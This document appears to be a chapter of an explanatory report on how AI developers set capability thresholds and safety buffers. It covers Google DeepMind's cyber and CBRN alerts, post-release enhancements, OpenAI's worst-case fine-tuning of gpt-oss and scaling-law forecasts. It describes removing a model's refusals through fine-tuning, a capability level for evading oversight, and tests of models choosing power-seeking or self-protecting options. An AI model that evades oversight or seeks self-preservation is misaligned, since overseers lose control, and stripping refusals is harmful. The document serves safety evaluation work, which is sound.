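In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, the critical level at which a model could cut the resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. The March version solved 11 of 28 medium challenges in Google DeepMind's new benchmark and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced security professional. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised model might do so within a few months. The company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

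The next alert was a harder test of the buffer. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, is a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind ran the full set of tests because the model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The cyber alert also continued, though the model solved no more of the hard challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

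The company also could not yet say whether Deep Think had reached the critical level itself in the chemical and biological domain. It released the model with additional safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and the power to disable abusive accounts, and continued its analysis. It later concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below this alert threshold in the spring. If the buffer had been as large as intended, the next model tested should have fallen between the alert threshold and the critical level. Instead, within about four months, Google DeepMind had a model that it couldn't confidently place below the critical level. The company later concluded that the prediction had been right, but it couldn't be sure of that when it released the model. It caught the problem because of the additional rule to test any model that might represent an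 exceptional jump. A company that tested only on a fixed schedule might have missed it.

Before the next report, the company changed its definitions in a third version of the framework, from September 2025, which tied the critical levels more closely to the harm that a model would add in the real world. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, placed the newer model below the chemical and biological alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although it scored higher on some biology benchmarks. The company said its revised framework was better calibrated to real harm, and it kept the safeguards in place as a precaution. The new definition may well be better, but the two results can't show how fast Gemini models are approaching the critical level because they rely on different definitions.

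The cybersecurity alert remained in force. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models (4 in the earlier model cards). It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but the company's experts counted them because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly. Google DeepMind had expected models to outgrow this set and had prepared 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

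This result supports a finding about Gemini 3 Pro but is a poor basis for a forecast. The old test is nearly too easy to measure further progress, and a model that scores zero on the new one could be just short of solving its first challenge or several generations away. To estimate the distance, evaluators would need to use a test on which successive models score somewhere in the middle, or give partial credit for each stage of an attack that a model completes.

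ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' published terms, reports in its *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold in 2026. The alert has therefore applied to successive models since spring 2025. An alert means only that a model may reach the critical level before the next tests, so the repeated alerts don't make the original warning wrong. But once a model has passed the alert threshold, the company can no longer rely on the buffer for its successors and has to test each of them directly.

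### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, a set of capability thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. A model at a Critical Capability Level could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A Tracked Capability Level marks a risk of harm that is "significant" but not severe, and it calls for lighter precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which the company updated when it added the new levels, presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

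Alert thresholds and Tracked Capability Levels both lie below a critical level, but they serve different purposes. An alert threshold warns that a model may reach the critical level before its next assessment. A Tracked Capability Level describes what a model can do now, and reaching one calls for an assessment of the remaining risk even if no model is likely to reach the critical level soon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, provides alert thresholds only for the critical levels. The company also runs early warning evaluations for the tracked levels, but it has not committed to a buffer below them, so a model may reach one before the company finds out.

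Version 3.1 also describes the alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, whereas the 2025 model card placed them significantly below. A smaller buffer need not be less safe if tests are more frequent, but the framework sets no maximum interval between tests, either in months or in effective compute. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside Google, with some exceptions for low-risk releases, and assesses later versions if they are substantially more capable. The buffer therefore has to cover any progress made between those assessments, including progress in models that only Google's staff are using so far.

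Google DeepMind can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic allowed something similar in 2023, and correcting a threshold that triggers too early is reasonable. However, a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to conclude that the threshold triggered too early. Such corrections would be easier to trust if Google DeepMind published the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

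So far there are two Tracked Capability Levels, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the additional tier but objects that it differs from the critical level only in using the word "significant" instead of "severe", and that the framework doesn't clearly distinguish the two words. Without that distinction, evaluators will find it hard to decide whether a model has reached the tracked level or the critical one.

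The other level concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to use facts about its own situation. A model reaches this level if, without further precautions, the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. The GovAI commentator calls this definition vague and can't tell which evaluations would show whether a model has reached the level. Google DeepMind used almost the same words in 2025 to define an exploratory Critical Capability Level, so this early warning isn't entirely new. Because the level is now in the lower tier, the company no longer needs a safety case (a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level) for a model that reaches it. However, in November 2025 the company had no explicit criteria for accepting this risk, and it now has to reassess the risk periodically once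 a model reaches the level, including the risk from use inside Google.

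## Allowing for improvements after a model is tested

A safety buffer has to cover improvements to the tested model as well as larger training runs. Even if a developer never trains a successor, people keep finding ways to make the existing model perform better, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo.

### How a finished model gets better

The gains come from four main sources:

- Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on specialised examples. It can teach a model a skill, and it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.
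- Tools such as a web browser or a command line let a model look things up and run programs.
- Agent software breaks a long task into steps, keeps notes, runs the model's code and feeds the error messages back to it.
- More computation per task lets a model reason for longer or make many attempts and submit the best one.

The developer controls only some of the improvements made to a model after testing. Anyone with access to the model can write agent software for it. Fine-tuning it without restrictions requires the weights, which outsiders have if the developer published them or someone stole them.

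AI models can now do part of the work of improving a model after it is tested. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote agent software for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, without changing the model itself. GPT-5.4-mini's scores rose more with this software than with software it wrote for itself. If this holds more widely, every new frontier model could make older models more capable, including ones that passed their safety tests long ago. The newest models may gain less, because there are no stronger models to write software for them.

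### Converting an enhancement into training compute

It is hard to compare gains on different tests, because ten points on a maths exam may be a bigger improvement than ten points on a general quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into a common unit. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ gets a higher score with some enhancement. If a developer would need computation $C'$ to train a model that got the same score without the enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is

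$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

An enhancement with a gain of 5 has the same effect on that test as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for small models with an enhancement that beat larger models without it. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights outscored one with 175 billion on mathematical word problems when a second trained model picked its best answers. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the enhancement improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did.

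| Enhancement | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9x on some benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10x |
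| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26x on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
| Agent software that searches through possible actions | Over 10x on a coding benchmark | None | 80x |
| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | Over 3,900x on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a 5x increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20x increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

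The individual figures are rough, and some are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. And if larger models hardly improve on a benchmark, even a modest gain equals an enormous amount of training compute. One calculation for a maths benchmark gave 1,200,000x, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible. When they repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller. Gains also can't be converted into training compute for tasks that no model can do without agent software, since there is no amount of training compute to compare with. Several of the dangerous abilities in company frameworks, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, are of this type.

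In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to a bigger change. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how much more training compute the older GPT-4o would have needed to match it. For early reasoning models, the estimate was on the order of 10x on three science and mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI released o1 as a new model, so it went through a new round of tests. If someone applied similar training to stolen or published weights, the result might not be tested.

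### The effect on a 6x buffer

If a model scores just under the trigger of a 6x buffer, the size Anthropic originally chose, an enhancement worth 5x leaves a factor of only 1.2 (6/5) before the model reaches the feared level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, the developer's next models will close that gap in about a month. An enhancement worth 20x takes the tested model itself past the feared level by a factor of more than three (20/6).

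Several enhancements can also arrive together. Two 5x enhancements would give a 25x gain if their effects multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect the combined gain is smaller, because a second enhancement probably adds less on the same task, but they had too little data to check.

These calculations overstate the danger in one respect. If the testers already used an enhancement, such as the now familiar step-by-step reasoning, the test result includes its effect and the buffer doesn't have to cover it. The buffer only has to cover what people will discover or improve before the next test, and some techniques probably give only a one-time gain. Taking the most common of many answers, for instance, is simple and leaves little room for improvement, whereas agent software and training data still had plenty of room when the survey appeared.

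It is also unclear how a gain on a maths or coding benchmark relates to a dangerous ability. Most enhancements help only with some tasks, so a 20x gain on one benchmark doesn't bring a model 20x closer to every threshold. But an attacker cares about only one task and can choose the enhancements that help with it. To size a buffer, a developer would need to know how much the best enhancements improve performance on the dangerous task itself between one test and the next. Davidson and colleagues listed the rate of improvement over time as a question for future research.

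They also suggested that a developer could partly replace the buffer by watching how its customers use a model and cutting off risky modifications. This works only while the developer controls access to the model.

### More computation per task

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on each task, which keeps tests affordable and makes models comparable. For a long time these limits did little harm, because many models got stuck early and extra tokens mostly added cost.

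That seems to have changed in cybersecurity around November 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular made a similar change to its tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

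Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If $s(T)$ is the success rate with $T$ tokens and $k$ is the gain per doubling, then

$$s(T) = s(T_0) + k \log_2 \frac{T}{T_0}.$$

In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between these figures, so $k$ is about 5.4 percentage points. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, but if it held for another doubling, to 100 million tokens, the model would reach about 35%.

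The same formula describes how an unchanged model becomes more dangerous as prices fall. If the price per token halves, an attacker with the same budget can buy twice as many tokens, which in this example raises his success rate by 5.4 percentage points. Attempts are already cheap, with those at AISI's limit averaging around $10 and none costing as much as $60. Evaluators face a large bill because they have to run many tasks several times each.

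Extra spending may not help attack and defence equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on offensive hacking challenges rose steadily with spending, but that the strongest models came close to their best results on defensive investigations within about 20 uses of a tool.

#### Where extra computation helps

Researchers at AISI then tried larger budgets in other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. They let the models summarise their earlier work when it became too long, and submit new answers after a first attempt. For the five other benchmarks, they compared the largest budget commonly used in published tests with their own:

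| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
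| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The results behind the two largest averages varied a great deal between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual budgets on the software benchmarks were already large, which left less room for improvement. The cybersecurity results are more worrying, because all ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack against a whole network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

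Extra computation probably helps most when a model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. In the cybersecurity tests, models always got this feedback, which is fairly realistic, since a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out, so a developer might reasonably make a smaller allowance for computation in biology. The flat result on HealthBench fits this idea, but HealthBench measures medical advice, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons.

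#### What a fixed budget hides

A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled human would need for the task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 2.5 million would have recorded even the most capable model as failing.

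The token limit therefore has a large effect on a model's time horizon. AISI estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is rough. In May, AISI had said it could not calculate a time horizon without the lower limit, because the latest models succeeded too often and its tasks were too short to show where the models would start to fail.

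Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a developer always tests with the same small token budget, it may underestimate how capable its current model is and how fast its models are improving. A safety buffer based on those tests would then be too small.

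Testers can check whether a test stopped too early by comparing the success rate at half the token limit with the rate at the full limit. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, its success rate is still rising and the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as nearly flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. AISI is working on ways to predict results at high token limits from runs with lower limits.

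Even a long test may not use tokens in the most effective way. Evaluators often estimate an attacker's chances by letting a model try a task many times. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), an attacker with a small computing budget could do better than this by repeatedly refining the model's instructions. The gains were largest in environments where an agent could start afresh after each failure. An attacker on a live network often can't start afresh, because failed attempts may alert the defenders.

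### Training a model for the worst case

A developer can also train its own model for a harmful purpose, then test the modified model to estimate what real attackers could achieve. This is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, and the developer can't stop people from modifying the model or withdraw it later.

OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with good technical knowledge, specialised data and at most several million dollars' worth of computation. This attacker could do a lot of additional training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

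The OpenAI researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This cut its refusal rate to almost zero, and with some care they preserved its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both times they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. They compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields.

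In biology, scores on many tests rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too soon. It completed none of the simulated attacks on computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

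They also tried giving the model more attempts, and estimated from the results that it would need 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't. On a multiple-choice biology test, taking the model's most common answer across many attempts didn't help.

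OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how tests of modified versions of the model informed the decision to release it. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even these versions had not reached the High capability threshold. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well.

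The comparison with o3 is useful because OpenAI had already studied o3 in detail. But the result probably falls slightly short of a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had used fairly small training sets and simple agent software, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had also put less effort into the competing models, so those models' worst-case capabilities may be higher than measured.

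More importantly, the estimate reflects the methods of August 2025, but the weights will stay available indefinitely, so attackers can use better agent software and cheaper computation in later years. A developer would need to add a margin for these improvements, and that margin would again be a forecast. The study is still much better evidence than testing only the released version, which scored zero on one of the biology tests because it refused to answer.

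### From a small test to millions of users

Heavier use of a model can also bring out harmful behavior that testing missed. A harmful response that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of a thousand requests, but it will appear regularly in a service that handles billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small test that produced no harmful responses.

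Jones and colleagues rely on the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model refuses in one test may produce harmful instructions in one of every 10,000 attempts. They measure the chance of a harmful answer for every request in the test and call it the elicitation probability. Even if all the recorded answers are safe, these probabilities show how close some requests came to producing a harmful one.

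Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. To predict how high these will be in a larger set, the researchers use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which is higher for more dangerous requests. The theory suggests that the score of the most dangerous request among $n$ should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

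$$\psi_n \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n.$$

They estimate the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests typically succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. On the fitted line, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests would succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 2%. The total risk can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 10,000 requests each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

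Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

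The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so being wrong by that much often made little practical difference. As a shortcut, most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected full answers and counted how many contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts in that experiment of whether the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

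They forecast misaligned behaviour with similar success. They gave a model many different instructions about its role and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-protecting option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was about five percentage points. But a model's choice in such a question may not match what it would do in a real task.

The method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test and differ only in number. Ordinary customers' requests may come close to this, but attackers learn which requests work and adapt. The researchers also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test requests to billions of real ones spans about six.

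This kind of forecast estimates how often a model will do something it can already do. If a model can't design a working attack, asking it a billion times is unlikely to help. The forecast doesn't cover abilities that a new tool or further training would add, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement after each such change. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure the model's behaviour on real requests after release, so that the developer can estimate how much longer it can run the model before the risk becomes too high.

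## Predicting scores from training compute and smaller models

Before a large training run, a developer can train a series of much smaller models in the same way, measure how they improve with more compute, and extend the trend to the planned run. METR's template for safety frameworks relies on these trends, which are called scaling laws. Scaling laws give good forecasts of how well a model will predict text, but much less reliable forecasts of the abilities that capability thresholds describe.

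### From compute to error to score

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its average error, called the loss, is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. The loss falls smoothly as training runs get larger. To forecast a score on a task, researchers usually predict the loss from the size of the training run and then predict the score from the loss.

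Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a power law to predict the loss:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the correct answers to the task's questions, $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and $B$ and $\beta$ describe how it falls as the training data grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so $N$ and $D$ together determine the compute.

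An S-shaped curve then converts the loss into a score:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

$\text{Acc}$ is the share of questions the model gets right, $b$ is the score it would get by guessing, and $a + b$ is the curve's upper limit. $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve. The constant $k$ sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as the loss falls. Researchers estimate all these constants from the small models.

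Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests. Training the small models took about 1% of the computation used to train the two large ones. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of the tests, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points. The predictions were too low on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Errors in this direction are dangerous in a safety forecast because they understate what a model can do. The largest errors tended to be on tests where a small model's results fluctuated late in training, so a developer can tell in advance which forecasts to trust least.

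Meta used the same two steps for a much longer extrapolation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company related compute to loss in runs of up to $10^{22}$ operations, then forecast the ARC-Challenge score of a model to be trained with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. The forecast was only slightly too low. However, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the curve from loss to score. Those models were trained with more compute than the small runs, so this step required less extrapolation. Meta published the result for only one benchmark.

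Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors of the two steps compound. They predict the score directly from compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is the accuracy, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale $Q$ so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula on smaller runs and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about 2 points on 12 benchmarks. The worst miss was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems.

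Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict scores without first predicting the loss, and missed by more than 30 points on average. The setups differed, since Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed in this test. Still, the two teams reached opposite conclusions about which method is better, so a company that publishes such a forecast should also publish its method. Krajewski and colleagues also left out models that scored within five points of guessing, because those scores were too noisy. Their formula therefore can't forecast an ability until small models show some of it.

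They extended the formula to models that make several attempts at a programming problem:

$$\ln(-\ln Q(C,n)) = \ln A + \alpha \ln C + \beta \ln n + \delta \ln C \ln n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $Q(C,n)$ is the chance that at least one succeeds, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are further constants. The last term accounts for extra attempts helping more when the model has had more training. The average error was 2.8 points on larger runs or more attempts than the fit included. A developer could use a similar method to estimate what an attacker with many attempts could do with a model the developer has not yet trained.

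### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this kind by a leading developer. OpenAI fitted the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. $L(C)$ is the loss after training with compute $C$, $a$ and $b$ describe its decline (so $b$ is negative), and $c$ is the part that more compute can't remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training started, OpenAI used the formula to predict its final loss on the company's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

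OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. It used an approximate power law for the average logarithm of the success rate:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over a set of problems $P$, the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100 will both usually fail a single attempt, but the logarithms of their pass rates are clearly different.

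OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

To estimate pass rates, OpenAI had to restrict the method to problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. This is a serious limitation for safety because a small model might never complete a long cyberattack, however many attempts it gets, so there would be no pass rate to extrapolate.

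GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, whatever its outcome. Earlier OpenAI models did worse as they got larger, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a poor score, but GPT-4 did far better. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs. It considered such predictions important for safety and hoped that other developers would make them too.

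### When the loss is a poor guide

These successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task scores, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Another curve might fit some of the remaining cases, but a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the large model's score.

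Changes in training data make scores especially hard to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if their sizes or architectures differ, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. But developers often change the mix between model generations. If a developer adds more biology papers, for instance, its old curve for predicting biology scores from loss may no longer apply.

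An average loss also leaves out a lot of information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual S-shaped curve for relying on one average to predict every task, and instead trains a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens and from earlier scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the loss with other statistics of a model's predictions. Its method forecast a model's later ARC-Challenge scores, using data from earlier in the same training run, with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with 7 and 13 for two curves based on loss. On ARC-Easy, however, it missed by about 5 points, while one of those curves was almost exact.

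### How a small error moves the forecast

Suppose a developer wants to know how much compute a model would need to pass half the tasks in a hacking test. A common choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0% to 100%. It becomes a straight line if one uses the log-odds of success:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = u + v\log_{10} C.$$

Here $s$ is the score as a fraction, $C$ is the training compute, $u$ sets the position of the curve, and $v$ is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute.

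A model trained with $10^{25}$ operations scores 10%, and one trained with $10^{26}$ scores 20%. Their log-odds are $-2.20$ and $-1.39$, a gain of 0.81. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so reaching it requires a further gain of 1.39. At that rate, this takes $1.39/0.81 \approx 1.71$ more tenfold increases, for a total of about $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations.

Now suppose the second model's score should have been 25%. Its log-odds are then $-1.10$ and the gain is also 1.10, so it needs exactly one more tenfold increase, and the crossing falls at $10^{27}$. An error of five percentage points has moved the forecast fivefold. An error in the other direction has a much larger effect:

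| Second model's score | Gain in log-odds per tenfold compute | Forecast compute for a score of 50% | Forecast score at $10^{27}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.46 | $6 \times 10^{29}$ | 22% |
| 20% | 0.81 | $5 \times 10^{27}$ | 36% |
| 25% | 1.10 | $10^{27}$ | 50% |

Errors of this size are common. If a model's true success rate is 20% and the test has 100 independent tasks, chance alone will put the score off by five points or more about a quarter of the time. Weak elicitation can cause errors as large. In AISI's cyber test example, each doubling of the token budget raised the score by about 5.4 points.

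The choice of curve matters less when forecasting the score of a particular training run. For a run of $10^{27}$ operations, the three curves predict scores between 22% and 50%, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach 50% differ by a factor of more than 500. A developer can therefore predict the next model's score more reliably than the compute needed to reach a distant threshold.

A forecaster also needs results from more than two models to check whether the logistic shape is right, because any curve with two constants can fit two results perfectly.

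### Using public models instead of new training runs

Few organisations can afford to train a long series of models, but hundreds are publicly available. Comparing them by compute alone doesn't work well because some developers get much better results than others from the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead compare models by their scores on ordinary benchmarks.

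They collected results for 77 models from 21 families, such as the Llama 2 models, and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few numbers. One number, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, for reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97%. Within a family, these numbers rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

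$$S_m \approx \theta_f \ln C_m + \nu_f.$$

$S_m$ is the set of three numbers for model $m$, and $C_m$ is its training compute. For the family $f$, $\theta_f$ describes how efficiently it turns compute into ability, and $\nu_f$ is its starting level. The model's error rate $E_m$ on a harder task then follows from

$$\ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha,$$

where $\beta$ gives a weight to each of the three numbers, $\beta^{\top} S_m$ is their weighted sum and $\alpha$ is a constant. Families differ in how they turn compute into general ability, but the second formula is the same for all of them.

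In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were good even for some tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable, and far better than predictions from compute alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than a backtest because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that had not come out.

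They also used the results of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks with many steps. The prediction required GPT-4's measured scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it was about an existing model. To forecast a planned model, a developer would also have to predict its benchmark scores, and a new training method could change how efficiently the model family turns compute into capability.

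The method is probably most useful when the target test is slow or expensive. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a regression with the same advantage, which would limit new human trials to spot checks and models whose predicted uplift exceeds a threshold. But the benchmarks that predict biological risk may not predict progress in cyberattack capabilities.

### Detecting an ability before it appears

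None of these methods works well if every existing model scores no better than guessing, because flat scores give no indication of when they will start to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial solution. After fine-tuning on a task, weaker models began to beat guessing, and with more training examples, even weaker models did so.

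They model performance as a flat line that starts to rise at some level of loss:

$$\text{Perf} = A\max(E(d) - L, 0) + B, \qquad E(d) = k(\log d)^{\gamma} + c.$$

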